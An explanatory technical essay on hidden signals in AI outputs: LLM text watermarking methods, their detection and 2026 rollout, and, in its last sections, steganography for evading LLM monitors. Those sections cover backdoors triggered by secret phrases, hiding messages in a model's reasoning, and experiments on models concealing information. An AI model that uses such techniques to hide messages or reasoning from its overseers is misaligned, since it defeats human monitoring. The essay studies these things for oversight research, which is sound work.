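The networks did this because the training objective rewarded the first network for producing realistic maps and both networks for reconstructing the original photograph accurately. A normal map does not contain enough information to reconstruct the photograph, since many photographs, with different roofs and trees, correspond to the same map. Storing the missing details in a faint pattern kept the map realistic and allowed an accurate reconstruction. The training software adjusted the two networks together, so the second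 learned to read the pattern as the first learned to write it.

Chu and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They added random noise to the maps. Noise of about three levels was enough to change the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.
- They added smoother noise, which varied gradually from one pixel to the next. This did little damage, so most of the information must have been in the fine detail.
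- They pasted a tree into a photograph at two different places, recorded how each tree changed the map, and added both changes to the original map. The second network drew both trees.
- They started from an arbitrary map and searched for a small change that would make the second network produce a photograph of their choice. They succeeded with virtually any map, and the change they needed became smaller as training went on.

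The last test, an adversarial attack, connects the two subjects. Training had in effect turned the first network into a generator of adversarial examples for the second, and had made the second easier to attack. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in other systems, but it shows that a signal can be hidden without any intent to hide it. This can happen whenever training rewards a model both for passing on information and for making its output look normal.

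The JPEG result is encouraging for anyone who wants to block such a signal, because they can destroy the fine detail by compressing every image, without having to detect a message.

### From pixels to tokens

An update changes a model's weights rather than its input, but the same arithmetic applies because a weighted sum depends on its weights in the same way as on its inputs. Suppose the colour values in the 224-by-224 image average 0.5. Raising every weight by 0.0001, which is 1% of the average weight in the example, raises the score by about 7.5. If each weight instead moved up or down by 0.0001 at random, the score would typically change by about 0.02. Rounding errors from quantization are closer to the random case, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights in a coordinated way. The size of a change to the weights is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the outputs.

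An attacker calculates a perturbation for a particular image and can leave all others untouched. But raising every weight in a model would raise the score of every image, and an ordinary test would reveal that immediately. So an update meant to stay hidden has to leave the answers to most requests almost unchanged.

CycleGAN is a closer comparison than the panda, because its hidden signal is in the model's output, which is also what reviewers of a language model look at. But text does not have anything like a one-level change in brightness. A model writes either "Tuesday" or "Wednesday", with nothing in between, and the reader can see which. (Text can contain characters that take up no space on the screen, but a simple program can find them.)

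A hidden change in text therefore has to affect which acceptable word the model picks or how often it picks that word, as in the Tuesday update.

Text leaves much less room for hidden changes than an image does. If each colour value in a 224-by-224 image can either stay the same or move by one level, the image can carry 150,528 yes-or-no choices, or about 19 kilobytes of data. Suppose a 300-token answer has 30 places where either of two words would do equally well. It can carry only 30 such choices, which is less than four letters in ordinary computer text. A longer message, or a pattern that stands out from chance, needs more text, which is why watermarks that shift word frequencies are easier to detect in long passages than in short ones. The same limit applies to each training example, but a developer may train a model on thousands of them.

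## Text watermarks that readers do not notice

A text watermark is spread over the many small choices a model makes between acceptable words, so no single word reveals it. A program with the key can usually detect it within a few hundred tokens. Researchers have probably measured watermarks better than any other deliberate change to a model's output that people miss. Companies needed to know whether customers would mind, and Google tested a watermark on nearly 20 million answers before adopting it for its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted watermarks in 2026 to comply with a European law.

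### Green lists

The easiest method to follow comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In its simplest version, the software does this each time the model is about to pick a token:

1. It runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list of equal size.
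3. It draws the next token from the green list only.

A writer who knows nothing about the lists picks a red token about half the time, while the marked text contains none. A text of 16 tokens has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being all green by accident. A program can check a text without the model by rebuilding each list from the token before it and counting the green tokens. If the provider mixes a secret key into the hash, only someone with the key can rebuild the lists.

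Banning half the vocabulary damages the text, however. The token after "Barack" is almost certainly "Obama", but "Obama" would be on the red list half the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose a softer rule that adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before the softmax step. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's probability from 50% to 88%. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is red while every alternative is green, the same bonus lowers its probability only to 99.3%. The bonus therefore mostly affects word choice where the model was undecided.

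Text marked this way contains some red tokens, so the detector measures how far the number of green ones exceeds what chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{g - cT}{\sqrt{T\,c\,(1-c)}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $c$ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, and $g$ is the number of green tokens. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the size of a typical chance fluctuation. If half the vocabulary is on the green list, a text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones by chance, with a typical fluctuation of about 7. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has a $z$ of 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts exceed.

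That is decisive for a detector checking one text, though a detector checking a million unmarked texts would still flag about 30 of them. A reader would have to notice that 65% of the tokens, instead of 50%, came from hidden lists that change at every step. A word that is green after "very" may be red after "quite", so the model does not consistently favour particular words that a reader could spot.

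The researchers tested the soft rule on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, generated by OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The texts had 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were passages where the model had few plausible next tokens, typically because it was repeating something from its training data. Repetition can also make the detector flag human writing. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a journalist who keeps using the full name adds a green token every time. Counting each pair of tokens only once fixes this.

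### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google put into Gemini, uses a knockout tournament instead of a bonus. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it picks each token:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key.
2. From the result, it gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
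3. It draws candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and a likely token may fill several of the places.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value for that round goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
5. The winners meet in the next round, where their values are different. The last token left is the one the model writes.

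The winner tends to be a token with more 1s than average. The detector uses the key to work out the values again and averages them over the whole text:

$$S=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} v_{t,\ell}$$

Here $m$ is the number of rounds and $v_{t,\ell}$ is the value of token $t$ in round $\ell$. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. Extra rounds provide more evidence per token, but with diminishing returns, because each round uses up some of the randomness in the model's choice. Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates for every token, so the software does an equivalent calculation, which slowed a small model by 0.57%.

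### Effects on word choice

Both methods favour some words over others at each step, but only one of them does so without changing how often each word appears on average. Suppose a model would write "long" 90% of the time and "lengthy" 10% of the time. The watermark favours "long" in a quarter of cases, "lengthy" in another quarter, and neither in the remaining half. With a single tournament round, the probability of "long" becomes:

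| Method | "Long" favoured | Neither favoured | "Lengthy" favoured | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No watermark | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 98.5% | 90% | 54.9% | 83.4% |
| Tournament, two per match | 99% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Tournament, three per match | 99.9% | 90% | 72.9% | 88.2% |

With two competitors, the software draws "long" twice 81% of the time, "lengthy" twice 1% of the time, and one of each 18% of the time. The favoured word wins every mixed pair, so "long" wins 99% of the time when the watermark favours it and 81% when the watermark favours "lengthy". The average is still 90%, the same as without the watermark.

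Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark with this property non-distortionary, and Google chose one for Gemini. Green lists and tournaments with larger matches are distortionary. They leave a stronger pattern, so the detector needs less text, but the model uses its second choice more often. With the green list in the table, "lengthy" appears about 17% of the time instead of 10%.

However, a "non-distortionary" watermark preserves a model's word probabilities only on average over all possible keys, and a provider may use only one. Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's watermark, gave an example in an interview for a Chinese news report, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). Without a watermark, a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely on average over all keys,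 but any single key makes one more likely than the other.

As a result, someone who asks the same question many times gets less varied answers than before, a drawback that Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. Newer designs are meant to limit this effect. OpenAI's caps how much of the model's randomness the key may use up, and Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a watermark that uses several hidden sets of keys. SynthID-Text also switches off when the same four tokens come up again in an answer, because pushing the model the same way each time could send it into a loop.

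The watermark does not work when the model has only one possible next token, as at temperature zero. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, so better models may be harder to watermark.

### What people could tell

In the Gemini experiment, Google sent a random share of requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. People could rate any answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Over nearly 20 million answers, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Both differences were well within what chance would produce. (Both rates are shares of the same total, so the two differences ought to be equal, and the mismatch is probably rounding.)

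These figures include only answers that somebody rated. If users rated one answer in 100, Google would have had about 100,000 ratings for each version. If 80% of those ratings were positive, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point. The experiment is good evidence that the watermark didn't make people less satisfied with Gemini.

The ratings don't show that people could not tell the versions apart, because nobody asked them to, and each person saw only the answer they were rating. The technology writer John Gruber makes a similar point in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He writes that he isn't going to give a chatbot a thumbs-down for listing bananas among its favourite fruits where pineapple would have fitted better. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o had the same weakness.

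Google also ran a smaller test in which raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. The answers were to 3,000 questions and came from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model. Raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This test comes closer to measuring whether people notice the watermark, because the raters saw both versions. But people can find two answers equally good and still tell them apart, as most could if one used American spelling and the other British.

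In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text* (2026), Goedecke asked visitors to his website to pick out watermarked answers. He used an open model, Qwen3-30B, to write three answers to each of ten questions, and watermarked one of the three with SynthID-Text. Random guessing would score 3.33 out of 10 on average.

The first 278 people averaged 3.92 out of 10, with an unexpected cluster at 6. Goedecke had put the marked answer first in six of the ten questions, so anyone who always chose the first option scored 6. After he reshuffled the answers, 73 people averaged 3.4. The quiz later spread, and at about 4,700 responses the average was 3.44.

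Goedecke does not claim that this was a scientific study. He tallied the scores by counting how many people visited each results page, and anyone could have faked those visits. He thinks the mean is slightly above 3.33 because some people still chose the first option every time, a strategy that now scored 4.

The average score of 4,700 people guessing at random should fall within about 0.04 of 3.33, so the excess does need explaining. Goedecke's explanation would cover all of it only if about one participant in six had clicked the first option every time. If the total includes the 278 people from the flawed round, they account for about a third of the excess. Everyone also saw the same ten questions, so one accidentally clumsy answer could have shifted all the scores in the same direction.

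Even if the whole excess were skill, readers would have found the watermark 34.4% of the time instead of 33.3%, a difference too small to help anyone judge a particular text. About 2% of pure guessers score 7 or more, which is over 90 people in a group that size, so guessing could explain why some commenters scored 7 or 8 and believed they had worked out how to spot the watermark.

### The European rule and the 2026 rollout

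Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. Tools that make minor edits are exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

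A machine-readable mark does not give readers a visible notice. The Act puts most of the duty to inform readers on the organisations that publish AI content, but exempts them when a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most readers of marked text will therefore see no sign of the mark.

About 190 organisations signed a voluntary code on how to comply, and 82 of them signed the section for providers. The code doesn't settle which techniques to use. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards and expects providers to combine several. An image file can include signed information about the image's origin. Text loses any such information when someone copies it out of a chat window, so marking text depends mainly on the watermark.

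Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (14 August 2026) says that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text and that readers will not be able to distinguish marked from unmarked text. It cites Anthropic's internal testing, which found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and the two Google experiments. The Google experiments measured satisfaction and quality, so they do not establish that readers cannot tell the difference. The claim is probably true, but its most direct public support is an informal quiz on another company's model.

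The watermark applies to Claude worldwide. By 3 December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for every model in its table, back to Claude Opus 3. Six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature. The older models were therefore updated with a new sampling rule but kept their names, and most of their users would never have discovered the change if Anthropic had not announced it.

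OpenAI took a narrower approach in October. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere can switch the watermark on for some models, but otherwise it stays off. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

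In OpenAI's own tests, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where fewer words would fit at each point. At a 1% error rate, it would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million unmarked texts. Mistral reports detection rates of 91–95% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

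Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets the public use its detector. Anthropic's is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, along with some companies that must check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It says it is not making the tool public online because of missed watermarks and false alarms. In an earlier explainer, Goedecke wrote that the law will eventually require free detection for every EU citizen.

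### Objections and replies

Gruber's main objection is that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing. He wants the best word at every point, and a watermark changes the choice of words for a purpose that has nothing to do with him. 404 Media similarly objected that Anthropic was changing how its AI writes altogether.

Anthropic replies that the model already uses a random number to choose when several words would do, and that the watermark only changes where that number comes from. It compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no different for the players, but anyone who knows pi can check the moves afterwards.

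Anthropic has the stronger argument about average quality. Gruber argues that a watermark must make text worse because it sometimes raises the probability of a worse word. A non-distortionary watermark does this, but it lowers that probability just as much at other times, so "lengthy" still appears 10% of the time. His argument works against green lists, the method he describes, but Claude does not use them. Against a non-distortionary watermark, his argument is an objection to choosing words at random at all, which temperature zero avoids by always picking the most probable word.

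The Monopoly comparison leaves out repetition. With one fixed key, the same four tokens always lead to the same place in pi, so they always give the same "dice roll". This doesn't harm someone reading one answer, but someone who generates a hundred product descriptions from one prompt might find them a little more alike.

Gruber also complains that Anthropic protects precision in code but not in prose, since Anthropic says code carries less of the watermark. Code carries less because it often has only one correct next token, which leaves no choice for the watermark to influence. The same is true of the answer to a sum. But this answers Gruber's complaint only if two words are interchangeable whenever the model finds them about equally likely, and a careful writer may think they are not. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, notes that many of Gruber's critics debated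 how anyone would define or measure quality.

A more practical worry is that people who use Claude to tidy their own writing will end up with a document that looks machine-made. Axios raises this concern about press releases. Anthropic answers that light proofreading leaves most of the words unchanged, so few words could carry the watermark.

The green-list figures give a rough idea of how much of a text a model must rewrite before a detector flags it, although Claude's method is different. About 80% of the tokens in Kirchenbauer's marked texts were green. If a model rewrites 20 tokens of a 200-token text, the expected count is 106 green tokens and $z$ is 0.8, far below the threshold. If it rewrites half, the expected count is 130 and $z$ is 4.2. A text that a person half wrote can therefore set off the detector. Anthropic says that a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and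 that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark, even if every idea came from a human author.

People who want to hide their use of AI can rewrite the text. Anthropic says a complete rewrite removes its watermark, but expects the mark to survive light editing. Fairly light editing seems to weaken OpenAI's mark. When testers replaced 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms, detection fell from 92% to 66%. When they replaced 25%, it fell to 17%.

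One likely reason for such a steep fall is that each token also helps set the values for the tokens after it. If the hash covers the last four tokens, as in Google's experiments, a token's reading survives only when that token and the four before it are unchanged. Replacing 10% of tokens at random leaves 59% of the readings intact, and replacing 25% leaves only 24%.

Gruber also objects to Anthropic applying a European rule worldwide. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. OpenAI's decision to start with the EU makes that explanation less convincing, though the two companies are marking different ranges of products.

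His argument about who can check is stronger. Anthropic wrote that the watermark lets "you" find out whether Claude probably produced a text, at a time when only Anthropic had the key. The private preview has since widened access a little, but ordinary users still depend on the company, both to check a text and to know what the pattern contains. Anthropic says that its watermark reveals nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. However, a provider could give each customer a different key, and customers could not tell by reading the text. Outsiders can test for some kinds of watermark, but cryptographers have proved that others are undetectable without the key.

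## Signals that only a key holder can detect

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) proves that a language model's outputs can carry a watermark that is computationally undetectable without the key. This matters for oversight because it limits what any test of a model's outputs can find without that key.

### The definition

Christ and colleagues define undetectability through a game. A tester can send prompts to two models. One is the original, and the other is either the original again or the watermarked version. The tester may send any prompts at all and may choose each one after reading the earlier answers. At the end the tester outputs 1 for "watermarked" or 0 for "not watermarked". The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient testing program $D$,

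$$\Big|\Pr[D(\text{original},\text{original})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{original},\text{marked}_k)=1]\Big|\le \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here $k$ is a randomly chosen key and $\lambda$ is its length in bits. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $\lambda$. The term on the right shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of $\lambda$, so it soon becomes tiny as the key gets longer. A program that guesses at random outputs 1 half the time in both cases, which makes the difference zero, and the definition requires that no efficient program do noticeably better.

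This standard is strict because it covers every feasible test, including those nobody has invented yet, and because the tester has the original model for comparison, which someone reviewing a silent update often lacks.

### How the watermark works

The simplest version works on whole answers. The software generates an answer and feeds it and the key into a function whose results look random. If the result starts with ten zero bits, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the software discards it and generates another. A key holder can check any text by running the same function. To everyone else, the choice between answers looks random and unrelated to their content, so each answer stays as likely as before. But the software has to generate about a thousand answers for every one it sends, and about one unmarked text in a thousand passes the check by accident.

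The main version is much cheaper because it works on one small choice at a time:

1. The software treats each token as a string of 0s and 1s. Seventeen binary digits are enough for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens.
2. For each digit, the model's probabilities imply some chance $p$ that it is a 1. Ordinary software would draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and write a 1 if $u$ is at most $p$.
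3. At the start of an answer, the watermarking software does the same. It also adds up how surprising its choices have been. A digit that had probability $q$ adds $-\log_2 q$ bits of surprise, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0.014 bits for a digit that was 99% certain.
4. Once the total reaches $\lambda$ bits, say 128, the software takes the text so far as a seed. From then on it calculates each $u$ from the key, the seed and the digit's position, using a pseudorandom function. This is a function whose results nobody can feasibly tell from random numbers without the key.

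Each digit keeps its original probability, because $u$ is still at or below $p$ with probability $p$. The seed prevents the repetition that weakens simpler watermarks. If $u$ depended only on the key and the position, every answer would use the same sequence of numbers, and a tester could look for the resulting similarities. Seeds rarely repeat, because two answers almost never share an opening that contains 128 bits of surprise.

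The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. It doesn't know where the seed ends, so it tries every possible opening of the text as the seed, recalculates the numbers that would have followed, and gives each later digit $x$ a score:

$$s(x,u)=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{1}{u} & \text{if } x=1\\[2mm] \ln\dfrac{1}{1-u} & \text{if } x=0\end{cases}$$

In unmarked text, $u$ has nothing to do with the digit, and the score averages 1. In marked text, a 1 appears only where $u$ was small enough, and a small $u$ gives a high score. The average rises to $1+H\ln 2$, where $H$ is the digit's entropy, meaning its average surprise in bits:

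| Chance that the digit is a 1 | Entropy (bits) | Average score, unmarked | Average score, marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The detector adds up the scores and flags the text if the total is far enough above the number of digits. If a model's writing averages one bit of surprise per token, the software uses about 128 tokens for the seed, and the mark takes roughly another 1,300 to stand out at a false-alarm rate of a few in 100,000. Together that is about 1,000 English words. The proof uses a much more cautious threshold, which is 128 typical chance fluctuations above the average when $\lambda$ is 128.

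### Why a tester without the key fails

The proof starts with an imaginary version of the software that looks up each $u$ in a table of true random numbers, with a separate entry for every seed and position. If no two answers share a seed, this version never reads an entry twice, so every $u$ is a fresh random number and the answers have exactly their original probabilities. A tester could notice a difference only if a seed repeated. With $\lambda$ at 128, the chance of any repeat in a billion answers is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹.

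No computer could store such a table, so the real software uses a pseudorandom function instead. If a testing program could detect this version's watermark, anyone could use that program to tell the function from the table by running the watermarking software with each and comparing the verdicts. Cryptographers believe that nobody can feasibly tell the two apart, so no such testing program should exist.

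This belief depends on one unproven assumption, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Hash functions seem to be one-way, because anyone can compute a file's hash quickly but nobody knows a practical way to construct a file with a given hash. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function.

Some such assumption is unavoidable, because the answers do contain the mark. Christ and colleagues proved that a tester with unlimited computing time could find it by collecting answers and trying every key. If the key has 128 bits and the software marks nearly every answer, their calculation implies that about 1,280 answers from each model are enough. A watermark like this is therefore statistically detectable with a few thousand answers but computationally undetectable, because the tester would have to try far too many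 keys.

### Why predictable text cannot carry the mark

At temperature zero, a model gives one fixed answer to each prompt. A watermark would have to change that answer, so a tester could see the change by asking each version once.

Answers that vary only a little have the same problem. An answer with 10 bits of surprise has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so a prompt can have at most 1,024 answers that are at least that likely. A tester can send the prompt a million times to each version, count how often each answer comes up, and see which ones the watermark favours. With 128 bits of surprise, the tester would practically never see the same answer twice, so the counts would be useless. Christ and colleagues proved that if a watermark marks a fair share of the answers with up to $t$ bits of surprise, a tester can find it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with $t$. Their software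 therefore starts marking only after 128 bits.

An answer can carry a mark only if that particular answer is surprising enough. High average surprise across all answers is not sufficient. A model might refuse 99% of requests in the same words and answer the rest with long, unpredictable stories. Its average entropy could be arbitrarily high, but the refusals still could not carry a mark.

The original scheme works only if a long enough stretch of the text survives unedited. Later designs replace the pseudorandom numbers with a pseudorandom code, a sequence that looks random but that a key holder can recognise even after parts of it have changed. These designs survive more editing, but they required the text to be less predictable. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) reduces this requirement with a watermark that survives the random replacement of almost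 half the tokens, provided that some fixed share of the tokens in a long enough passage each had at least one bit of surprise. But the watermark relies on a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions, namely that a particular problem involving noisy equations is very hard to solve.

### What such a change can hide

A benchmark can tell two models apart. If a watermark cut a model's accuracy on mathematics questions from 80% to 75%, a reviewer who gave each version about 1,100 questions would have an 80% chance of noticing. This test is efficient and needs no key, so the watermark would fail the definition. The same argument rules out an improvement in accuracy, a rise in flattery, or any other difference that a program could measure in the answers.

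The watermark can hide only a signal, so a provider cannot use it to conceal a smaller model or a general gain in some dangerous skill. If the provider adds the watermark to an update that also changes the model's abilities, the usual tests will detect that change as easily as they would without the watermark.

However, the argument covers only behaviour that a tester can trigger without the key. A model that misbehaved only when a prompt contained a secret 128-bit phrase could still satisfy the definition, because a tester would have no realistic chance of guessing the phrase.

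More access to the model does not necessarily help a reviewer find the signal. The logprobs are the same with and without the watermark, and so are the weights and the activations. The difference is in the software that draws the tokens. Someone who could read that code would see that it calculates its "random" numbers from a stored key and the preceding text. (Ordinary programs also get their random numbers from a formula, so the reviewer has to check what goes into the formula.)

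### Testing for the watermarks that companies use

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* that Christ and colleagues' scheme was not yet practical, mainly because it generated text slowly. Simpler schemes take their seed from the last few tokens, whether or not those tokens were surprising. A tester can make the same few tokens come up repeatedly and look for a preference that depends on them.

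Gloaguen and colleagues built three tests on this sort of weakness. All three use only the text of a model's answers.

In their test for green lists, the tester prompts the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The given part of the sentence starts with a phrase such as "I bought" and ends in one digit repeated several times. The tester tries about ten beginnings and nine digits and collects 100 answers for each combination. An unmarked model may choose mangoes more often than other fruits, but this tendency should not depend much on the digit. Under a watermark, the digits determine which fruits are on the green list, so the model might choose mangoes often after a row of 3s and rarely after a row of 7s, whatever the beginning. To check whether chance could explain such a pattern, the tester shuffles the results 10,000 times and counts how often a pattern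 at least as strong appears.

Another family of watermarks uses a fixed list of secret numbers and starts each answer at a random point in the list. A list of 256 numbers has only 256 starting points, so the model can give at most 256 different answers to a prompt. A tester can check for this by asking the model 1,000 times to continue "This is the story of". An unmarked model should produce 1,000 different stories, while a marked model would produce an average of about 251 with 256 starting points, or about 791 with 2,048.

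Some schemes switch the watermark off when the same preceding tokens come up again. For these schemes, the tester asks the model to choose between two fruits 75 times when the watermark should be off, then 75 times when it should be on, and compares the answers.

At OpenAI's prices in late 2024, the green-list test cost less than $3 and the other two $0.30 or less. Gloaguen and colleagues tried all three on seven open models. In the typical run, each test detected only the kind of watermark it was meant for, and none flagged an unmarked model. The tests missed some watermarks, though. On Qwen2-7B, the green-list test typically missed the watermark in two of eight settings.

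They then tried the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, above their threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no watermark.) They drew no conclusion about whether the models had watermarks. The results make an ordinary watermark from one of the three families less likely, since the tests usually found these on open models, but the tests could have missed a scheme built on a different idea.

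SynthID-Text, Google's tournament watermark, came out after the first version of that study. The green-list test detected it on a local copy of Gemma-7B, with a median p-value over 100 runs that rounded to zero. The test works because the same preceding tokens always push the model in the same direction. The tester has to work out exactly how many preceding tokens the scheme uses. If the repeated digits run longer than that, the software detects the repetition and turns the watermark off.

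In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) report no reliable evidence of a watermark on the Gemini 1.5 API. This agrees with Google's statement at the time that it watermarked only text from the Gemini app and website. They did not test the app or website, which are unsuitable for sending thousands of similar prompts.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, so the fruit test is an obvious one to try. The test may be less effective against the newer designs from OpenAI and Mistral, which are meant to limit the repetition it exploits. Using several keys is not enough to hide a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues still detected the watermark when the software picked one of three green-list keys at random for each answer.

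The researchers also applied Christ and colleagues' main idea to a simple watermark, adding it only where the preceding tokens had been surprising enough. This made the watermark harder to detect for both outsiders and the key holder. The outsiders' test lost power faster, so the idea does work, but the researchers left open whether anyone could build a practical watermark that was both strong and well hidden.

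These tests let customers check what a provider says about its watermark. A positive result shows that a model's outputs carry a watermark, but determining whether a particular essay came from that model requires the key.

### From a watermark to a hidden message

Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking content. In the classic example, from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, two prisoners want to plan an escape in letters that a warden will read. Encrypted letters would make the warden suspicious, so the prisoners need letters that look as if they contain no secret.

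The cryptographer Christian Cachin measured how well such a message is hidden by the divergence between ordinary text and message-carrying text. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a text $x$ when there is no message and $Q(x)$ is its probability when there is one, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the divergence is zero, any given wording is equally likely in both kinds of text, and the warden can only guess, even with unlimited computing power. If it is small, the warden needs many letters to tell them apart. The update that made "Tuesday" slightly less likely has a divergence of about 0.0013 bits per answer. Divergences add up over independent answers, so someone who knew the exact probabilities before and after the update would need about 3,300 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of false alarm.

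Nicholas Hopper and colleagues instead gave a computational definition, which requires that no feasible calculation can tell the two kinds of text apart. Christ and colleagues use the watermarking version of this definition.

A watermark with a single key conveys only that a certain model wrote the text. It can carry more if the software has several keys to choose from. With 1,024 keys, the choice conveys 10 bits, enough to identify one customer in 1,024. The key holder reads the message by trying each key on the text. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in the survey *SoK*, note that watermarks can also carry long messages, for example to show which model produced a text. The model's freedom in choosing words limits how long the message can be.

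The provider's software controls the random numbers, so it can send such a message without changing the model's probabilities. A model doesn't control those numbers and can only send a message by changing its probabilities. A reviewer with access to logprobs might therefore notice that the model had become oddly certain about word choices where it used to be undecided.

To notice a hidden message, a reviewer needs to know what the model's text looks like without one. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is often impossible for the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because researchers would have to know which reasoning was innocent before they could collect examples of it. Strange wording is also a poor guide. Anwar and colleagues show an oddly worded passage of reasoning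 from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether it was harmless or an attempt to encode something.

One proposed way to detect hidden signals is to measure how much a text helps different readers. Suppose a model's reasoning raises its own accuracy on a set of programming tasks from 40% to 90%, a gain of 50 percentage points. A trusted model of similar ability, which would not know any hidden code, reads the same reasoning and improves only from 40% to 50%, a gain of 10 points. The 40-point difference between these gains is the "steganographic gap", and it suggests that four-fifths of the useful information was available only to the first model.

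This approach can work even if the message is perfectly hidden in Cachin's sense, because the reviewer observes the intended reader, which can decode it. This does not contradict the proof about watermarks, which concerns a tester who has only the text. But the reviewer needs access to the intended reader and has to guess which task the message helps with. The trusted model must also be about as capable as the intended reader, or the gap in their performance may show only that the trusted model is worse at the task.

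### What current models can do

Most experiments on models' own ability to hide messages instruct or train the model to do it. They test whether models can hide messages, but provide little evidence about whether models do so of their own accord.

*The steganographic potentials of language models* (2025) reported preliminary results in which commercial models, when prompted, passed on short messages of up to 24 bits with up to 65% accuracy, mostly undetected. Open models trained for the task passed on about 4 bits with up to 60% accuracy.

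*NEST* (2026) tested 34 models on two skills that secret reasoning would require, hiding information they already have and working something out while hiding the steps. The models could hide information they already had. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded every time when it had to hide a sequence of eight single-digit numbers in an unrelated answer. With four-digit numbers, it got 92% of the individual numbers right but only 54% of the complete sequences. None of the models could reliably work something out while hiding the steps. They did better on the hidden problems when they wrote meaningless filler than when they tried to hide real reasoning in their text. GPT-5.2 explicitly refused to hide information, but in 6 of 644 trials it partly did so anyway.

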